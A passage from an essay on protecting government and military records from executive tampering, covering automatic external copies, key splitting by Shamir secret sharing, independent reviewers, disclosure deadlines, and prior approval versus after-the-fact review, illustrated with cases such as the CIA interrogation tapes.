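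| The president dismisses the reviewer | No help | Leaves evidence for a successor | Brings in the public and the press | Others can carry on |
| The law protects the violator | No help | Supports impeachment or cases against subordinates | Adds political embarrassment | Same as a full copy |

Checkpoints are the easiest to accept, because they reveal almost nothing about an operation. If special forces headquarters had regularly sent a judge a checkpoint and a count of the entries, the British police could have worked out how many logged entries were missing, though not what they contained.

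A full copy would have preserved the contents of the CIA's interrogation tapes if it had left the agency early. Rodriguez ordered the tapes destroyed three years after the interrogations, when it was clear how damaging they were. A rule that automatically sends records outside the agency within a day gets them out before officials know which ones they will regret.

A committee that wants a safe copy of the record also needs to keep it on its own computer, in its own secure room. When Senate staff studied the CIA's interrogation programme, they read the agency's documents on computers at a CIA site. Senator Dianne Feinstein told the Senate in March 2014 that in 2010 the agency had removed their access to about 920 documents or pages it had already provided. The CIA's inspector general later found that five agency employees had improperly gained access to the committee's part of the network.

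The National Archives would be a less secure place to keep the record than it sounds, because it is part of the executive branch. Trump dismissed its head, Colleen Shogan, in February 2025 and made his secretary of state its acting head. Congress and the courts are safer, although the president also nominates the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

Every extra copy of the record gives spies another target. Cryptography can reduce this risk by letting an outsider hold an encrypted copy while others hold parts of the key. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a simple way to split a key. Suppose the key is 7 and there are five recipients. The software picks a second secret number, say 3, and gives the first recipient 7 + 3 = 10, the second 7 + 6 = 13, and so on up to the fifth, who gets 22. Any two recipients can recover the key. For example, the second and fifth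 hold 13 and 22, which differ by 9 over three steps, so each step is 3. Subtracting two steps from 13 gives 7.

One recipient alone cannot work out the key, because 13 could belong to many sequences. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders after division, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. They can also require three or four shares instead of two. The five recipients might be a judge, the GAO, the leaders of both parties on the intelligence committee and an inspector general. With a threshold of two, the minority party could open the log if the judge agreed, even if the majority wanted it kept closed.

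Sending the record to more people helps most when they do not depend on the same person. Suppose each of three recipients has a 30 per cent chance of ignoring a suspicious entry. If they decide independently, all three will ignore it about 3 per cent of the time. That figure could be close to 30 per cent if one president appointed them all and they follow his lead.

On 1 March 2026, a drone attack at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait killed six American soldiers. The Army's review of the attack shows why reviewers should get the evidence as well as the conclusions. The Army concluded that "every effort" had been made to protect the soldiers, but some sworn statements in its file described shortcomings and worries about the port's security, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Readers could see the conflict because the Army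 gave the heavily redacted file to the families and journalists obtained copies. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, a survivor had also sent a complaint to the armed services committees of both houses in November, which gave Congress an account separate from the Army's.

Automatic disclosure dates help when a government keeps finding reasons to wait, but they need a fixed starting point. For Minab, a deadline of 180 days from the strike would have passed in August 2026, whether or not the investigation had finished. Exceptions can also weaken a deadline. A 1992 law required the release of all remaining records on President John F. Kennedy's assassination by October 2017 unless the president certified that release would cause serious harm. Trump and then Joe Biden postponed the release of some records, and thousands of pages stayed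 secret until 2025. A legislature could let a judge, instead of the president, decide on any delay.

Each of these remedies needs a law that the executive obeys. The lawyers who rejected the Presidential Records Act could make a similar and probably stronger argument against a law requiring that military logs go to Congress, since the president is commander-in-chief. Existing copies would at least stay where they were while the courts decided.

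### Whether approvers are any safer

A leader who can influence reviewers can often influence approvers too. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, whose staff advise commanders on whether an attack is lawful. He said he did not want military lawyers to be roadblocks. In *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, DeCamp (2026) reports that Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, later introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cited the lawyers' removal and linked Hegseth's wider cuts to the Minab strike. The charge is political, and nobody has shown that the dismissed lawyers would have caught the error.

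A leader can also choose an approver who will agree with him. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) alleges in a lawsuit that Trump and his lawyers had already decided that the Presidential Records Act was unconstitutional when they asked the Office of Legal Counsel for an opinion saying so. Whether or not this is true, the office is part of the executive branch and the president appoints its head, so it would be a poor choice of approver for his use of military AI.

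Prior approval has a clear advantage over a log if the rule treats silence as refusal, because dismissing the reviewer then blocks the action. If an independent judge must sign before drones take off, for example, dismissing her keeps them on the ground until somebody replaces her. A minister who has broken the law can benefit from dismissing an inspector, because nobody then reads the log. Approval loses this advantage if the president can install an acting approver the same day.

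An approver with a real veto could also have blocked the next boat strike until she had read the orders. Wicker and Reed could only ask for the orders, and the strikes continued in the meantime.

Reviewers have longer to act than approvers do. A president needs to control an approver only when he wants her signature, but he has to keep every possible reviewer from acting for as long as the record survives and prosecution remains possible. In that time he may lose an election, or his party may lose the legislature. Yoon's prosecutors acted against him only after he had lost power and could no longer protect himself. Waiting helps much less when a leader has lifelong immunity, and an approver he cannot dismiss may then be the only official with any legal power over his order.
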